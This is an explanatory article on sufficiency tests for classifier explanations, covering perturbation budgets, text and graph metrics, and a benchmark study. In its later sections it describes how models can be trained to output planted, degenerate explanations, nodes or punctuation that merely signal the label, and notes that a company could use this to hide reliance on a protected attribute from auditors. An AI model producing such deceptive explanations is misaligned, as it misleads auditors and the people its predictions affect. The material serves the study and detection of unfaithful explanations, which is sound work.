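# Explanation sufficiency tests under perturbation: how verdicts depend on the number and size of perturbations allowed

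## What a sufficiency test asks, and two meanings of "budget"

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a digit from 0 to 9 for a scanned image. Most classifiers are now neural networks, and nobody can tell from a network's parameters why it labeled a particular review positive. Researchers therefore supply explanations for single predictions. A common kind of explanation is a part of the input, such as a few highlighted words or a patch of pixels, that supposedly accounts for the label. To check this claim with a sufficiency test, the tester keeps the highlighted part, changes the rest of the input, runs the classifier again, and rejects the explanation if the label changes.

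Auditors, developers and researchers use such tests for different reasons. An auditor may have to judge explanations from a company that has an incentive to make its own model look good. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, describe a firm that screens job applications, and they note that the European Union's AI Act can legally require explanations. Developers use the tests for debugging. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026), the input is a scene in which an autonomous system crashed, and the explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that still produces the crash when all the others are removed. An engineer can keep those obstacles, vary everything else and collect further crashes to study. Researchers use the tests to score explanation methods. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*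 (2026) adds features in the order each method ranks them until the subset suffices for the prediction, and treats a small subset as a sign of an accurate ranking.

### Sufficiency and necessity on one sentence

Let f be the classifier, x the input and f(x) the label. The input is made up of features, such as words in a text, pixels in an image, or nodes and edges in a graph. An explanation is a subset S of these features, and the complement is every feature outside S. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) treat highlighted text this way, as a set of positions and the words at those positions.

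For example, a classifier might count the approving and disapproving words in a review and output "positive" unless the disapproving words outnumber the approving ones. It would label the review "Great cast, lovely songs, thin plot" positive because it has two approving words (great, lovely) and one disapproving word (thin). If the proposed explanation is the single word "great", the complement is the other five words.

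An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when the tester keeps the explanation and changes the complement. If the tester deletes "lovely", the count is one against one, which still gives "positive". "Great" is sufficient under any combination of deletions from the five words, because "thin" can at best tie with it. But it fails if the tester replaces "lovely" with "dull", since the count becomes one against two and the label flips.

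An explanation is necessary, by contrast, if the prediction changes when the tester changes or removes the explanation itself. Deleting "great" leaves a tie and the label stays positive, so the word is not necessary under deletion. It is necessary under substitution, because replacing it with "awful" flips the label.

An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, describe a classifier that labels a graph positive if it contains at least one edge. Any single edge suffices for that label, but in a graph with several edges no single one is necessary. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, found a similar gap in large language models. They had eight models match clients with financial advisors and cite the three facts about the client that most influenced the choice.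 They then measured how often the choice changed when they altered one fact, and how often it survived when they kept that fact and masked the client's others. Rankings of the cited facts by these two measures correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model, so a test of one property is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

### The general question, and how much of it a tester can answer

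Without the film review, the question is this:

For every allowed x′ that agrees with x on S, does f(x′) = f(x)?

Much hangs on the word "allowed". On the strictest reading it admits every input that contains the explanation, including inputs longer than x. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, show how demanding this is. "Great" fails as soon as "not great" counts as an allowed input, and even a whole review can fail if a longer and less friendly text happens to contain it. In SST-2, a standard dataset for sentiment classification, they found that 21 per cent of the entries sit inside another entry with the opposite label. (SST-2 includes phrases cut from its own sentences, which makes such nesting common.)

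A weaker version of sufficiency considers only inputs that the tester can produce by deleting parts of x. Weinbauer and colleagues call this property deletion sufficiency and prove that some explanation always has it, since the whole input trivially does. Anyone can therefore pass a deletion test by highlighting everything. Dasgupta and colleagues weaken the requirement differently, by measuring the share of inputs that keep the label among those to which the explanation applies, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs in use. The result then depends on where the classifier is used. In their example, an animal recogniser's explanations ignore marsupials, which may be tolerable in North America but is not in Australia.

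Even the weakest of these readings usually covers too many inputs to check in full. Deletion alone yields 2ⁿ inputs for a complement of n features, which is 32 for the five words above and more than a trillion for forty. Substitution yields even more, since five positions and a dictionary of 10,000 words give 10²⁰ sentences.

So testers check fewer x′. Many test only one, which keeps the explanation and removes everything else. Others draw a sample of x′, or look only at inputs that already exist, as *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* does when it calls a subset sufficient if all instances in the dataset with the same values on it receive the same prediction. Using existing inputs saves the tester from inventing odd ones, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor who sees only predictions and explanations at randomly drawn data points may need an extremely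 large number of them. This is because in high dimensions the region an explanation covers is often so small that almost no other data point falls inside it.

A single x′ with a different label shows that the explanation is not sufficient in general, provided that x′ was allowed. A run that finds no such x′ shows sufficiency only for the inputs tried. "This explanation is sufficient" may therefore mean only that, for example, fifty random deletions left the label unchanged, and a fifty-first deletion or a first substitution could still change it. The verdict also depends on what the tester left in place. Pawar and colleagues kept the list of available advisors fixed while they masked facts about the client, so they describe their scores as sufficiency relative to that context.

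### Two budgets

A tester who wants a stricter test can try more inputs or allow bigger changes. The literature uses the word "budget" for both. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) use it both ways in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, a paper on graph neural networks (GNNs), which take graphs as input. In their main experiment, the budget is 50 perturbed graphs per explanation. In their account of one necessity metric, the budget is the number of edges to remove from a graph, which they set at 10 per cent of the average graph size. More broadly, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field's formulas in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found the same terms used for different quantities and different terms used for the same quantity.

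The number of tries, b, is how many perturbed inputs the tester evaluates for each explanation. The perturbation size is how far each of those inputs may lie from the original. It is a count r of changed features when the features are words or edges, and a distance ε when they are numbers, such as pixel brightness. Running the same perturbed input several times doesn't increase b or the perturbation size. Pawar and colleagues submitted each perturbed input to the model three times, which measures how consistent the model's output is on that input but leaves b at one.

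The film review shows what happens when only b grows. The explanation is again "great". Each try picks one of the other five words at random and replaces it with a random word from a list of 100, ten of them disapproving. The label flips, and the explanation fails the test, only if the try replaces "lovely" (one chance in five) with a disapproving word (one in ten), so each try has a 2 per cent chance of flipping it. The chance of at least one flip is 18 per cent with ten tries, 64 per cent with fifty and 98 per cent with two hundred. The explanation, the classifier and the size of each perturbation are the same in all three cases.

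We now increase only the size, r, for the better explanation, "great" and "lovely", and keep b at 50 tries. With r = 1, the tester replaces one of the remaining four words, which can raise the number of disapproving words to two at most. This ties with the two approving words, so the label stays positive however many tries the tester makes. With r = 2, the tester can turn, say, "cast" and "plot" into disapproving words, giving three disapproving words against two approving ones. One random double replacement in 200 does this, so fifty tries have a 22 per cent chance of producing a rejection. Extra tries cannot make up for a size that is too small, which is a good reason to report b and r separately.

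Some work does not use b. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses software to prove, without sampling, that a prediction stays constant under every change to the complement within a radius ε. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, raising the radius from 0.008 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from about 88 pixels to about 219, though individual images varied widely around both averages. An increase is expected, because the guarantee has to cover more distant changes and so more of the image has to be in the explanation.

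### Rejection rates and the two kinds of error

The rejection rate is the share of explanations that fail a sufficiency test. Azzolin and colleagues call it the rejection ratio, and they reject an explanation if the prediction changes on even one perturbed input. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing which explanations were tested.

A false acceptance occurs when a test passes an explanation that omits something the model relies on, and a false rejection occurs when it fails an explanation that contains everything the model relies on. Identifying either error requires knowing, independently of the test, what the model relies on. If the only standard were "no allowed x′ changes the label", every rejection would be correct by definition.

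Azzolin and colleagues trained models whose explanations they knew to be sufficient or insufficient. For sentiment classification, the explanations consist of a comma or a full stop. They put one of each in every sentence, so that the presence of these marks could not reveal the sentiment. The classifiers were still accurate, so they must have used other words. Any pass on these explanations is therefore a false acceptance, and the ideal rejection rate is 100 per cent. For other tasks, the explanations contain all the features known to bear on the label, so any rejection is false and the ideal rejection rate is zero.

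A high rejection rate for false explanations means little without a low rate for adequate ones, since a test that rejected everything would reject all the false ones too. In their results on handwritten digits converted into graphs, an existing test that replaces the complement with that of another graph rejected 99 per cent of the false explanations for one type of model, but also 75 per cent of the adequate ones. A test that keeps random pieces of the original complement rejected 100 per cent of the false explanations and 1 per cent of the adequate ones.

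If one changed prediction is enough to reject an explanation, another try can add a rejection but can't withdraw one. Raising b, the number of tries, therefore tends to reduce false acceptances, but it also makes false rejections more frequent if the perturbations can produce them.

Outside such experiments the tester faces a mixture. If a share q of the explanations omits something the model relies on, then

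rejection rate = q × (1 − false acceptance rate) + (1 − q) × false rejection rate,

where each error rate is a share of the explanations on which that error is possible. Suppose an auditor rejects 40 per cent of a company's explanations. A flawless test would give that figure if 40 per cent of them were bad. So would a test that wrongly fails two adequate explanations in five, applied to a company whose explanations were all in order.

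## How a test is built: perturbations, scores and verdicts

Both error rates in that formula depend on how the tester builds the test. The tester chooses a perturbation family (the kind of change the complement may undergo), generates perturbed inputs from it, measures how much the classifier's output changes on each one, combines the measurements, and decides whether to reject. Changing any one of these choices can reverse a verdict. Most current tests are based on a few designs published between 2019 and 2023, first for text and then for graphs.

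These designs usually need the classifier's probability as well as its label. Suppose the film-review classifier computes a margin m, the number of approving words minus the number of disapproving ones, and gives "positive" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, which still counts as positive. "Great cast, lovely songs, thin plot" has a margin of 1 and a probability of 0.73.

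### Deleting everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, released a benchmark of text datasets in which human annotators had marked the snippets that support each label. With it came a set of metrics for the snippets that explanation methods pick out. The sufficiency score among them is still the usual starting point for text. Its perturbation family is deletion, and it uses a single perturbed input, namely the explanation with nothing around it:

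sufficiency(S) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | S)

Here ŷ is the label the classifier gives the full text x, and p is the probability of that label. A low score is good. In the film review, "great" alone has a margin of 1, the same as the full text, so it scores 0. "Cast" alone has a margin of 0 and scores 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. "Thin" alone scores 0.46. "Great" and "lovely" together score −0.15, because deleting the other words removes the one complaint and makes the classifier more confident.

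Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, use a normalised version that counts such gains as zero and measures everything against a blank input:

s(S) = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | S))

normalised sufficiency = (s(S) − s(blank)) / (1 − s(blank))

After normalisation, higher scores are better. "Great" scores 1, "cast" scores 0 and "thin" scores −1. The 0 means that "cast" does exactly as well as an empty input, although its raw score looks tolerable.

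Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a subset, so the tester has to decide how many of the top words to keep. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that this number is hard to choose without human annotations, and that test scores are not comparable across datasets if each dataset uses its own number. The standard remedy is to compute the test score at several lengths, commonly the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words, and average the results. This takes five runs of the classifier, but each run evaluates a different explanation, so the number of tries b is still one. The shortest lengths can come to less than one word, as 5 per cent does for an average text in a sentiment dataset that Zhao and Aletras include, where texts average 18 words.

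This score cannot detect reliance on complement features that offset each other. "Great" scored a perfect 0 because the test deletes "lovely" and "thin" together and their effects cancel. Deleting only "lovely" would lower the probability from 0.73 to 0.50, and deleting only "thin" would raise it to 0.88, so the classifier uses both words.

### Masking words in proportion to their importance

Zhao and Aletras had two complaints about deletion. It treats all the kept words alike, however differently the explanation method weighted them, and it produces fragments unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Their alternative, soft erasure, works inside the input. A neural text classifier represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers. If the explanation method gives word i an importance aᵢ between 0 and 1, each number in that word's vector survives with probability aᵢ and otherwise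 becomes zero:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ, where each element of eᵢ is 1 with probability aᵢ and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication element by element. The word "great", with importance 0.9, keeps about nine tenths of its numbers, and "plot", with importance 0.1, keeps about one tenth. The tester then replaces S with the masked text x′ in the normalised formula. Two methods that agree on the top words but weight them differently now get different scores, and the tester doesn't have to fix a length in advance.

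With soft erasure, however, the explanation no longer stays fixed. Any word in it whose importance is not exactly 1 is damaged too, so a fall in probability may come entirely from that damage rather than from what the explanation left out. Soft erasure is better understood as a score for a whole set of importance weights than as a test of whether a particular subset is sufficient.

To check that the change was an improvement, Zhao and Aletras measured how often each metric rated a real explanation method above randomly assigned importances for the same text. Across five methods and four datasets, the share rose from 0.349 with deletion to 0.462 with soft erasure. Both figures are below one half, which is weak support for the metrics. However, the check assumes that real methods are more faithful than random ones, so the low figures may be partly due to the methods.

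Soft erasure cannot detect reliance on the length of a text, because every word keeps its place in the sequence even when its vector is all zeros. If a classifier labeled any review of more than forty words positive, it would also label every masked version of such a review positive.

### Three designs for graphs

A simple graph classifier, adapted from an example by Azzolin and colleagues, labels a graph positive if the graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and negative otherwise. Each graph also contains a single green node, which doesn't affect the label. One graph has 12 red nodes and 8 blue ones, so its label is negative, and the proposed explanation is the green node. A good test should reject this explanation because it omits everything the classifier uses.

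Fid-, which Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, define in their survey of the field, is the graph counterpart of the deletion score. The tester removes the complement, runs the classifier on the explanation alone, and averages the fall in probability over N graphs:

Fid- = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(ŷᵢ | Gᵢ) − p(ŷᵢ | Sᵢ)]

A second version replaces the probabilities with label matches. Later benchmarks kept the idea but changed the conventions. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Funke and colleagues, 2022) keeps the text score and its five lengths, so low values are good. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of graphs whose label does not change, so high values are good. Both benchmarks call the result "sufficiency".

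The green node passes Fid-. Removing the complement leaves no blue or red nodes, so blue does not outnumber red and the label stays negative. Fid- cannot detect reliance on the complement when the classifier's default answer happens to be the right one. The same green node would fail in every positive graph, so the rejection rate for this useless explanation would equal the share of positive graphs in the dataset.

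Fid- removes a whole subgraph, which Zheng and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* can shift the input away from the data the classifier was trained on. They proposed a class of metrics, including RFid-, that are more robust to this shift. In the version of RFid- that Azzolin and colleagues tested, the tester removes each edge of the complement independently with probability 0.9 and keeps all nodes. Each run of this procedure produces one perturbed graph, so b can now be larger than one.

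With a removal probability of 0.9, an average of two edges survive from a complement of 20, and none survive in 12 per cent of tries. The chance that at least half survive is less than one in 100,000. Fifty tries therefore mostly test the removal of nearly all the edges, and leave the removal of only a few practically untested.

RFid- never changes nodes, so for the green node the counts stay at 12 and 8 and the label cannot change, however many edges are removed. RFid- therefore cannot detect reliance on nodes and their features.

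Suf, from earlier work by Azzolin with other co-authors, replaces the complement. The tester picks a random graph with the same label from the same part of the dataset, removes its explanation, and puts the original explanation in its place. The tester then attaches the original explanation with random new edges, adding enough to match the original graph's total. The result resembles a real graph more than a lone green node does. But the donor graph is also negative, so both it and its complement have at least as many red nodes as blue ones. The label stays negative and the green node passes again. Suf cannot detect reliance on anything that the complements of same-label graphs have in common. This is a serious gap, because a classifier learns to use largely what graphs with the same label have in common.

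Azzolin and colleagues conclude more generally that anyone who knows a test's perturbation family can look for a bad explanation that the test will miss. Their test, EST (Extension Sufficiency Test), samples extensions, which are inputs made of the explanation plus some part of the complement. EST keeps each node of the complement, and each edge between the nodes that remain, with probability one half. For the green node, about 13 per cent of samples have more blue nodes than red ones, which flips the label.

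### From measurements to a verdict

With more than one perturbed input the tester has several measurements and needs a rule for turning them into a decision.

An averaging rule reports the mean. Rathee and colleagues use one for explanations made of node features, under the name RDT-Fidelity:

F(S) = E[ 1 if f(x′) = f(x), otherwise 0 ]

Here x′ keeps the explanation and fills the complement with random values drawn from those found across the dataset. E stands for the expected value, so F is the probability that the label stays the same. In the film review example, the test keeps "great" and replaces the other five words with random words from the earlier list. One word in ten on that list is disapproving, and we assume that none is approving. The label flips if at least two of the five replacements are disapproving, which has a probability of 8 per cent, so "great" has a fidelity of 0.92.

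More tries make this estimate more precise without biasing it up or down. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, which proposes a statistical layer for tests inside models, treats such a score as an expectation over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. It attaches confidence intervals that stay valid even if the tester checks the results as they come in. The distributions need to be stated because a tester who draws replacements from a different list is estimating a different quantity, and more tries will not remove the difference.

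The worst-case rule rejects an explanation if any perturbed input changes the prediction. With the same replacements and fifty tries, it rejects "great" with a probability of nearly 99 per cent. Both results are correct, because the average measures how the classifier usually behaves when "great" is present, while the worst case tests whether "great" alone guarantees the prediction.

Azzolin and colleagues chose the worst case for two reasons. In an average, many harmless perturbations can hide the rare one that exposes an omission. An average change in probability also has no natural cutoff, since its scale depends on the distance measure and any later rescaling. Their rule still involves some cutoffs, because they also count a prediction as changed if the classifier becomes very unsure, for example if a probability lands between 0.4 and 0.6 in a task with two labels. "Great" therefore fails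 when the tester deletes "lovely" and the probability drops to 0.50, even though the label is still positive.

A fixed threshold turns any continuous score into a verdict. "Cast" scored 0.23 on deletion, so it fails with a threshold of 0.20 and passes with 0.25, and the formula gives no reason to prefer either threshold. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, count a prediction as changed when it moves by more than an amount c. They search for the combination of c and neighbourhood size around the input that gives a feature subset its highest importance score, rather than fixing c beforehand. This is reasonable for ranking features, but an auditor who chose c after seeing the results could choose it to get a particular verdict.

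### Comparison with random explanations

Another way to find a cutoff is to compare the explanation with arbitrary ones of the same size. In the film review, "cast" beats only one of the five other words on deletion ("thin") and ties with two ("songs" and "plot"). "Great" beats four of the five and ties with "lovely", so we can tell it is the better explanation without setting a threshold.

*ICE* (2026) builds a full test on this comparison. It covers seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks: sentiment in short texts (SST-2), sentiment in long film reviews (IMDB), whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and the topic of a news item (AG News). The explanation is the 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) ranked highest by one of two attribution methods. One method ranks tokens by attention, the weight the model gives a token when it combines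 information. The other uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token.

The procedure scores the explanation under a perturbation, then scores 50 random sets of equally many tokens under the same perturbation. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats. Random selection would achieve 50 per cent. *ICE* labels an explanation faithful if its win rate is above 60 per cent, weakly faithful from 55 to 60, near random from 50 to 55, and anti-faithful, meaning worse than random, below 50. The 50 extra runs do not raise b for the explanation being tested, because they evaluate rival explanations.

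The whole procedure runs under two perturbation families, deletion and retrieval infill. Retrieval infill replaces tokens with others from the same collection of texts. The table gives the win rates for attention, with deletion first and infill second.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
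| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| LFM2 2.6B | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |

The gap is largest for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the same explanations of the same texts beat random ones 86 per cent of the time under deletion and 43 per cent under infill. In five of the 28 pairs, the win rate is above 55 per cent under one family and below it under the other. Neither family is uniformly stricter, since infill lowers most of the rates for short reviews but raises Llama 3.1's rate on long ones from near random to 75 per cent. The rate barely changes for some pairs, such as Qwen on e-SNLI, which makes their verdicts easier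 to believe. *ICE* recommends reporting at least two families and treating a disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

Two families of perturbations are still few, and the choice of perturbation can change the result. In a small trial with GPT-2 on 100 short reviews, attention had a win rate of 60 per cent under deletion but 13 per cent when a placeholder token replaced the missing words, because placeholders made this kind of model produce degenerate output. Infill is restricted by a blacklist that keeps words that suggest a label out of the replacements, since such a word could restore the label by itself and make an explanation look sufficient. The blacklist also rules out replacing "lovely" with "dull", the change that showed "great" to be insufficient.

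Across both attribution methods, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method did worse than random under deletion. Four of these used attention and 14 used gradients, half of all the gradient results. In one case, gradients on Llama 3.1 selected the word "a" from a snippet that called a film gorgeous, witty and seductive, and this choice did worse than every random set. Without a baseline, the deletion score would not have shown whether this explanation was bad.

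The count of 18 needs some caution because the category's cutoff is exactly 50 per cent, and the confidence intervals that *ICE* reports for other results extend about 2 to 5.5 points either side. DeepSeek's 49.4 per cent on AG News is therefore hardly different from chance, while GPT-2's 29.5 per cent for gradients on e-SNLI is certainly below it.

Win rates are also a poor guide to single explanations, which can beat most of their random alternatives without the margin being statistically significant. On BERT, an older text classifier, *ICE* found no significant explanations in 17 of 20 combinations of method and dataset. One method had an average sufficiency of 0.49 on short reviews but no significant explanations, while attention averaged 0.39 on long reviews and a third of its explanations were significant. A fixed threshold on average sufficiency would have ranked these two in the wrong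 order.

The main weakness of comparison with random sets as a test of sufficiency is that it is relative. If all 51 explanations are insufficient, the best one still beats the other 50. In a text where almost every word points to the same label, a sufficient explanation may do no better than the random sets, because they are sufficient too.

### Allowing more perturbations

Under the worst-case rule, adding new perturbations to those already allowed always makes a test stricter, as one would expect. Let P be the original set of allowed inputs for an explanation and Q the larger set, which contains P.

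1. If the rule rejects the explanation under P, then P contains some x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
2. Since Q contains all of P, this x′ is also in Q.
3. The rule therefore rejects the explanation under Q as well.
4. This holds for every explanation in the collection, and the number of explanations stays the same, so the rejection rate cannot fall.

The argument assumes that the classifier always gives the same output for the same input and that the tester evaluates every input in the set. It does not cover a tester who draws a fresh sample each time. If 2 of 100 allowed inputs flip the label, fifty random tries lead to a rejection 64 per cent of the time, as in the film review. If the tester enlarges the set to 10,000 inputs and none of the new ones flips the label, fifty tries lead to a rejection only 1 per cent of the time. Enlarging the set therefore makes the sampled test much more lenient,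 although a test of every input would be at least as strict as before. A tester who keeps the old tries and adds new ones avoids this problem.

The other rules offer no such guarantee, even when the tester evaluates everything. One example is a parity classifier that takes four features, A, B, C and D, but ignores A and labels the input "odd" or "even" according to how many of B, C and D are present. All four features are present at first, so the label is "odd". The proposed explanation is A, which has no effect on the label.

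Removing exactly one feature of the complement leaves two of the three that count and flips the label to "even". Removing exactly two leaves one and restores "odd". Removing all three flips the label back to "even". The table shows the share of allowed deletions that flip the label, for A and for the three other explanations of the same size.

| Deletions allowed | Explanation A | Explanation B, C or D | Worst-case rule on A | A against its rivals |
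|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one feature | 3 of 3 (1.00) | 2 of 3 (0.67) | reject | worse than all three |
| one or two | 3 of 6 (0.50) | 4 of 6 (0.67) | reject | better than all three |
| one, two or three | 4 of 7 (0.57) | 4 of 7 (0.57) | reject | equal to all three |

Each set of deletions contains the one above it. A fails the worst-case rule every time. The average change falls from 1.00 to 0.50 and then rises to 0.57, so a tester who rejects anything above 0.55 would reject A, then accept it, then reject it again. Compared with equally small explanations, A ranks last, then first, then tied, although it never becomes more informative about the label.

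The guarantee fails because the test averages the changes, not because it uses a cutoff. A tester who compared the largest change with 0.55 would keep the guarantee, because adding perturbations cannot lower a maximum. An average can fall if the new perturbations have milder effects than the old ones. A lower average under a broader test is therefore not evidence that the explanations were better.

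## A benchmark built from explanations known to be false

Azzolin and colleagues compared these test designs on a benchmark of planted explanations, including the comma and the full stop from the sentiment task. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and put the code on GitHub, so other researchers can run their own tests on the same models.

### Models that output their own explanations

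The models in the study are self-explainable graph neural networks. Each has two parts. An extractor e reads the whole graph G and gives every node a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the nodes with high scores form the explanation R. A classifier g then receives R and outputs the label:

f(G) = g(e(G))

This design withholds the complement from the classifier, but that doesn't guarantee a sufficient explanation, because the extractor still receives it. If the extractor works out the label by itself, it can pass the label on through its choice of nodes. The explanation then contains a signal instead of the reasons for the prediction.

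Researchers doubted such models before this study. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, compared explanations from several self-explaining graph models with random subgraphs of the same size. On one set of molecules, GISST's explanations had an average Fid- of 0.29, against 0.21 for random subgraphs (lower is better), although GISST's score varied a lot between runs. On another set, ProtGNN's explanations and random subgraphs both had a perfect score of 0.00 on a related measure. These comparisons could not show whether the explanations or the measures were at fault, because nobody knew what the models relied on.

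### How a green node can stand for a label

Azzolin and colleagues built a counting task in which this is known. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. The earlier green-node example comes from this task. The dataset has 5,000 random graphs with up to 100 red and blue nodes each. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, both unconnected to anything else. Because these two nodes appear in every graph, they carry no information about the label.

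A model can nevertheless use them as its only explanations and always be right:

- The extractor selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue ones, and the violet node otherwise.
- The classifier outputs "negative" for green and "positive" for violet. For anything else it gives both labels a probability of 0.5.

For a graph with 12 red nodes and 8 blue ones, this model outputs "negative" and gives the green node as its explanation. An engineer who believed the explanation would conclude that green nodes make graphs negative. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate. A model that swaps the colours, using violet for negative graphs and green for positive ones, is just as accurate, so the same explanation can accompany opposite labels in the two models.

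To show that the green node is a false explanation, a tester has to run the whole model, including the extractor, on each perturbed graph. If the tester deletes five red nodes, leaving seven red and eight blue, the extractor selects violet instead of green and the label flips. A tester who ran only the classifier on the selected node would see no change, because the classifier always gives a green node the same label.

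Theorem 1 of the study shows that degenerate explanations can be optimal by the standard used in training. It rests on four assumptions:

1. The true label is a fixed function of the graph.
2. The extractor is "hard", meaning that it gives each node either a score of 1 or one fixed lower score.
3. Every explanation contains at least one node.
4. The data has an anchor set, which is a set of nodes, one for each label, that all appear in every graph. Green and violet are the anchor set of the counting task.

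Under these assumptions, five published architectures (GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN) can each reach the lowest possible true risk while giving only anchor nodes as explanations. True risk is the training loss averaged over all the data the model could encounter.

The proof adds up the terms of each loss. The first term penalises wrong or unsure labels, and it is zero here because the signal always gives the right label with full confidence. Most of the architectures add a penalty that grows with the size of the explanation, and the smallest non-empty explanation is one node. In SMGNN this penalty is a constant times the share of nodes selected. The example graph has 22 nodes, and the constant was 0.4 in one of the study's experiments, so the penalty for the green node is 0.4/22, or about 0.018. A faithful explanation that survives every deletion would need eight red nodes, enough to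 tie with the eight blue ones, and its penalty would be about 0.145. The green node therefore has the lower loss. CAL has no such size penalty, so the two explanations have equal losses there.

A second theorem drops the requirement that the uninformative parts appear in every graph. They can be whole subgraphs that differ from graph to graph, provided none is larger than the genuine explanation for its label.

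Both theorems prove that such a model exists, but not that training will produce one. A single red node adds exactly as much to the loss as a single green one, so the loss does not favour green. The extractor must also be able to work out the label by itself.

### Planting the false explanations

Azzolin and colleagues did not wait for training to find these solutions. They chose a designated explanation for each label and added a term to the loss that pushes the relevance scores towards it:

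loss = classification loss + (1/|V|) Σᵤ BCE(e(G)ᵤ, pᵤ)

Here |V| is the number of nodes, e(G)ᵤ is the score the extractor gives node u, and pᵤ is the target, which is 1 for designated nodes and 0 for all others. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from its target. They switched off the architectures' own penalties on explanations, which could have conflicted with the new term. They also weighted designated nodes 10 times as heavily as other nodes in the counting task and 100 times as heavily in the other tasks, because designated nodes are rare.

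They applied this to four datasets and three architectures. Theorem 1 covers GSAT and SMGNN but not DIR, because DIR always keeps a fixed share of the nodes. The table gives each model's test accuracy in per cent, after normal training and then after planting.

| Task | Planted explanation | GSAT | DIR | SMGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: more blue nodes than red? | the green or the violet node | 100.0 → 99.1 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 100.0 → 100.0 |
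| Images: which handwritten digit? | background pixels whose position encodes the digit | 94.7 → 93.8 | 41.8 → 94.7 | 89.9 → 95.3 |
| Molecules: does it cause mutations? | hydrogen atoms or carbon atoms | 80.6 → 79.6 | 76.1 → 77.5 | 79.2 → 78.2 |
| Sentiment: positive or negative? | the comma or the full stop | 84.0 → 82.6 | 84.3 → 82.3 | 83.1 → 82.8 |

Planting never lowered accuracy by more than two points, and on the images it raised the accuracy of two models. But normal training ran for 100 or 200 passes over the data, while the planted models could train for up to 1,500, and Azzolin and colleagues stopped them once accuracy and loss had reached chosen levels. DIR's rise from 42 to 95 per cent may therefore partly reflect the longer training.

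The models also learned the designated explanations well. Azzolin and colleagues measured the match with the F1 score, which is high only if a model highlights most of the designated nodes and few others. It was above 92 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was SMGNN on sentiment, with 59 per cent, apparently because the test sentences are much shorter than the training ones. On validation sentences, which resemble the training data, its F1 score was 96.5 per cent. In examples from the test set, the model still gave the comma and full stop nearly the highest possible scores, but it also gave some ordinary words scores above zero.

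The explanations are certainly false on the counting task. For sentiment, a language model's vector for a comma can carry information about the words around it, so Azzolin and colleagues replaced the vectors of both punctuation marks with constants and left the marks unconnected to the sentence. The case is weakest for the molecules. Carbon and hydrogen are about equally common in both classes, but the arrangement of a molecule's carbon atoms might still carry information about its effects.

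Planting explanations this way requires full control of training. A company that sells predictions from its own model has that control and may also have a reason to hide its use of a protected attribute such as ethnicity.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

EST measures the largest change in output over all extensions of the explanation:

EST(R, G) = max over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d(f(G), f(G′))

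The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so G′ ranges over every subgraph of the original graph that contains the explanation. The function d is any suitable measure of distance between two outputs. In practice, Azzolin and colleagues sample b extensions by the coin-flip procedure described earlier, applying it first to the nodes of the complement and then to the remaining edges. They run the whole model on each sampled graph and take the largest distance between the original output and any of the new ones.

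The procedure deletes a much larger share of edges than of nodes, because an edge between two nodes of the complement survives only if both nodes and the edge itself are kept, which happens one time in eight. The perturbation size varies at random instead of being set by the tester, and a typical try removes about half of the complement's nodes. EST perturbs only by deletion and never adds or replaces anything.

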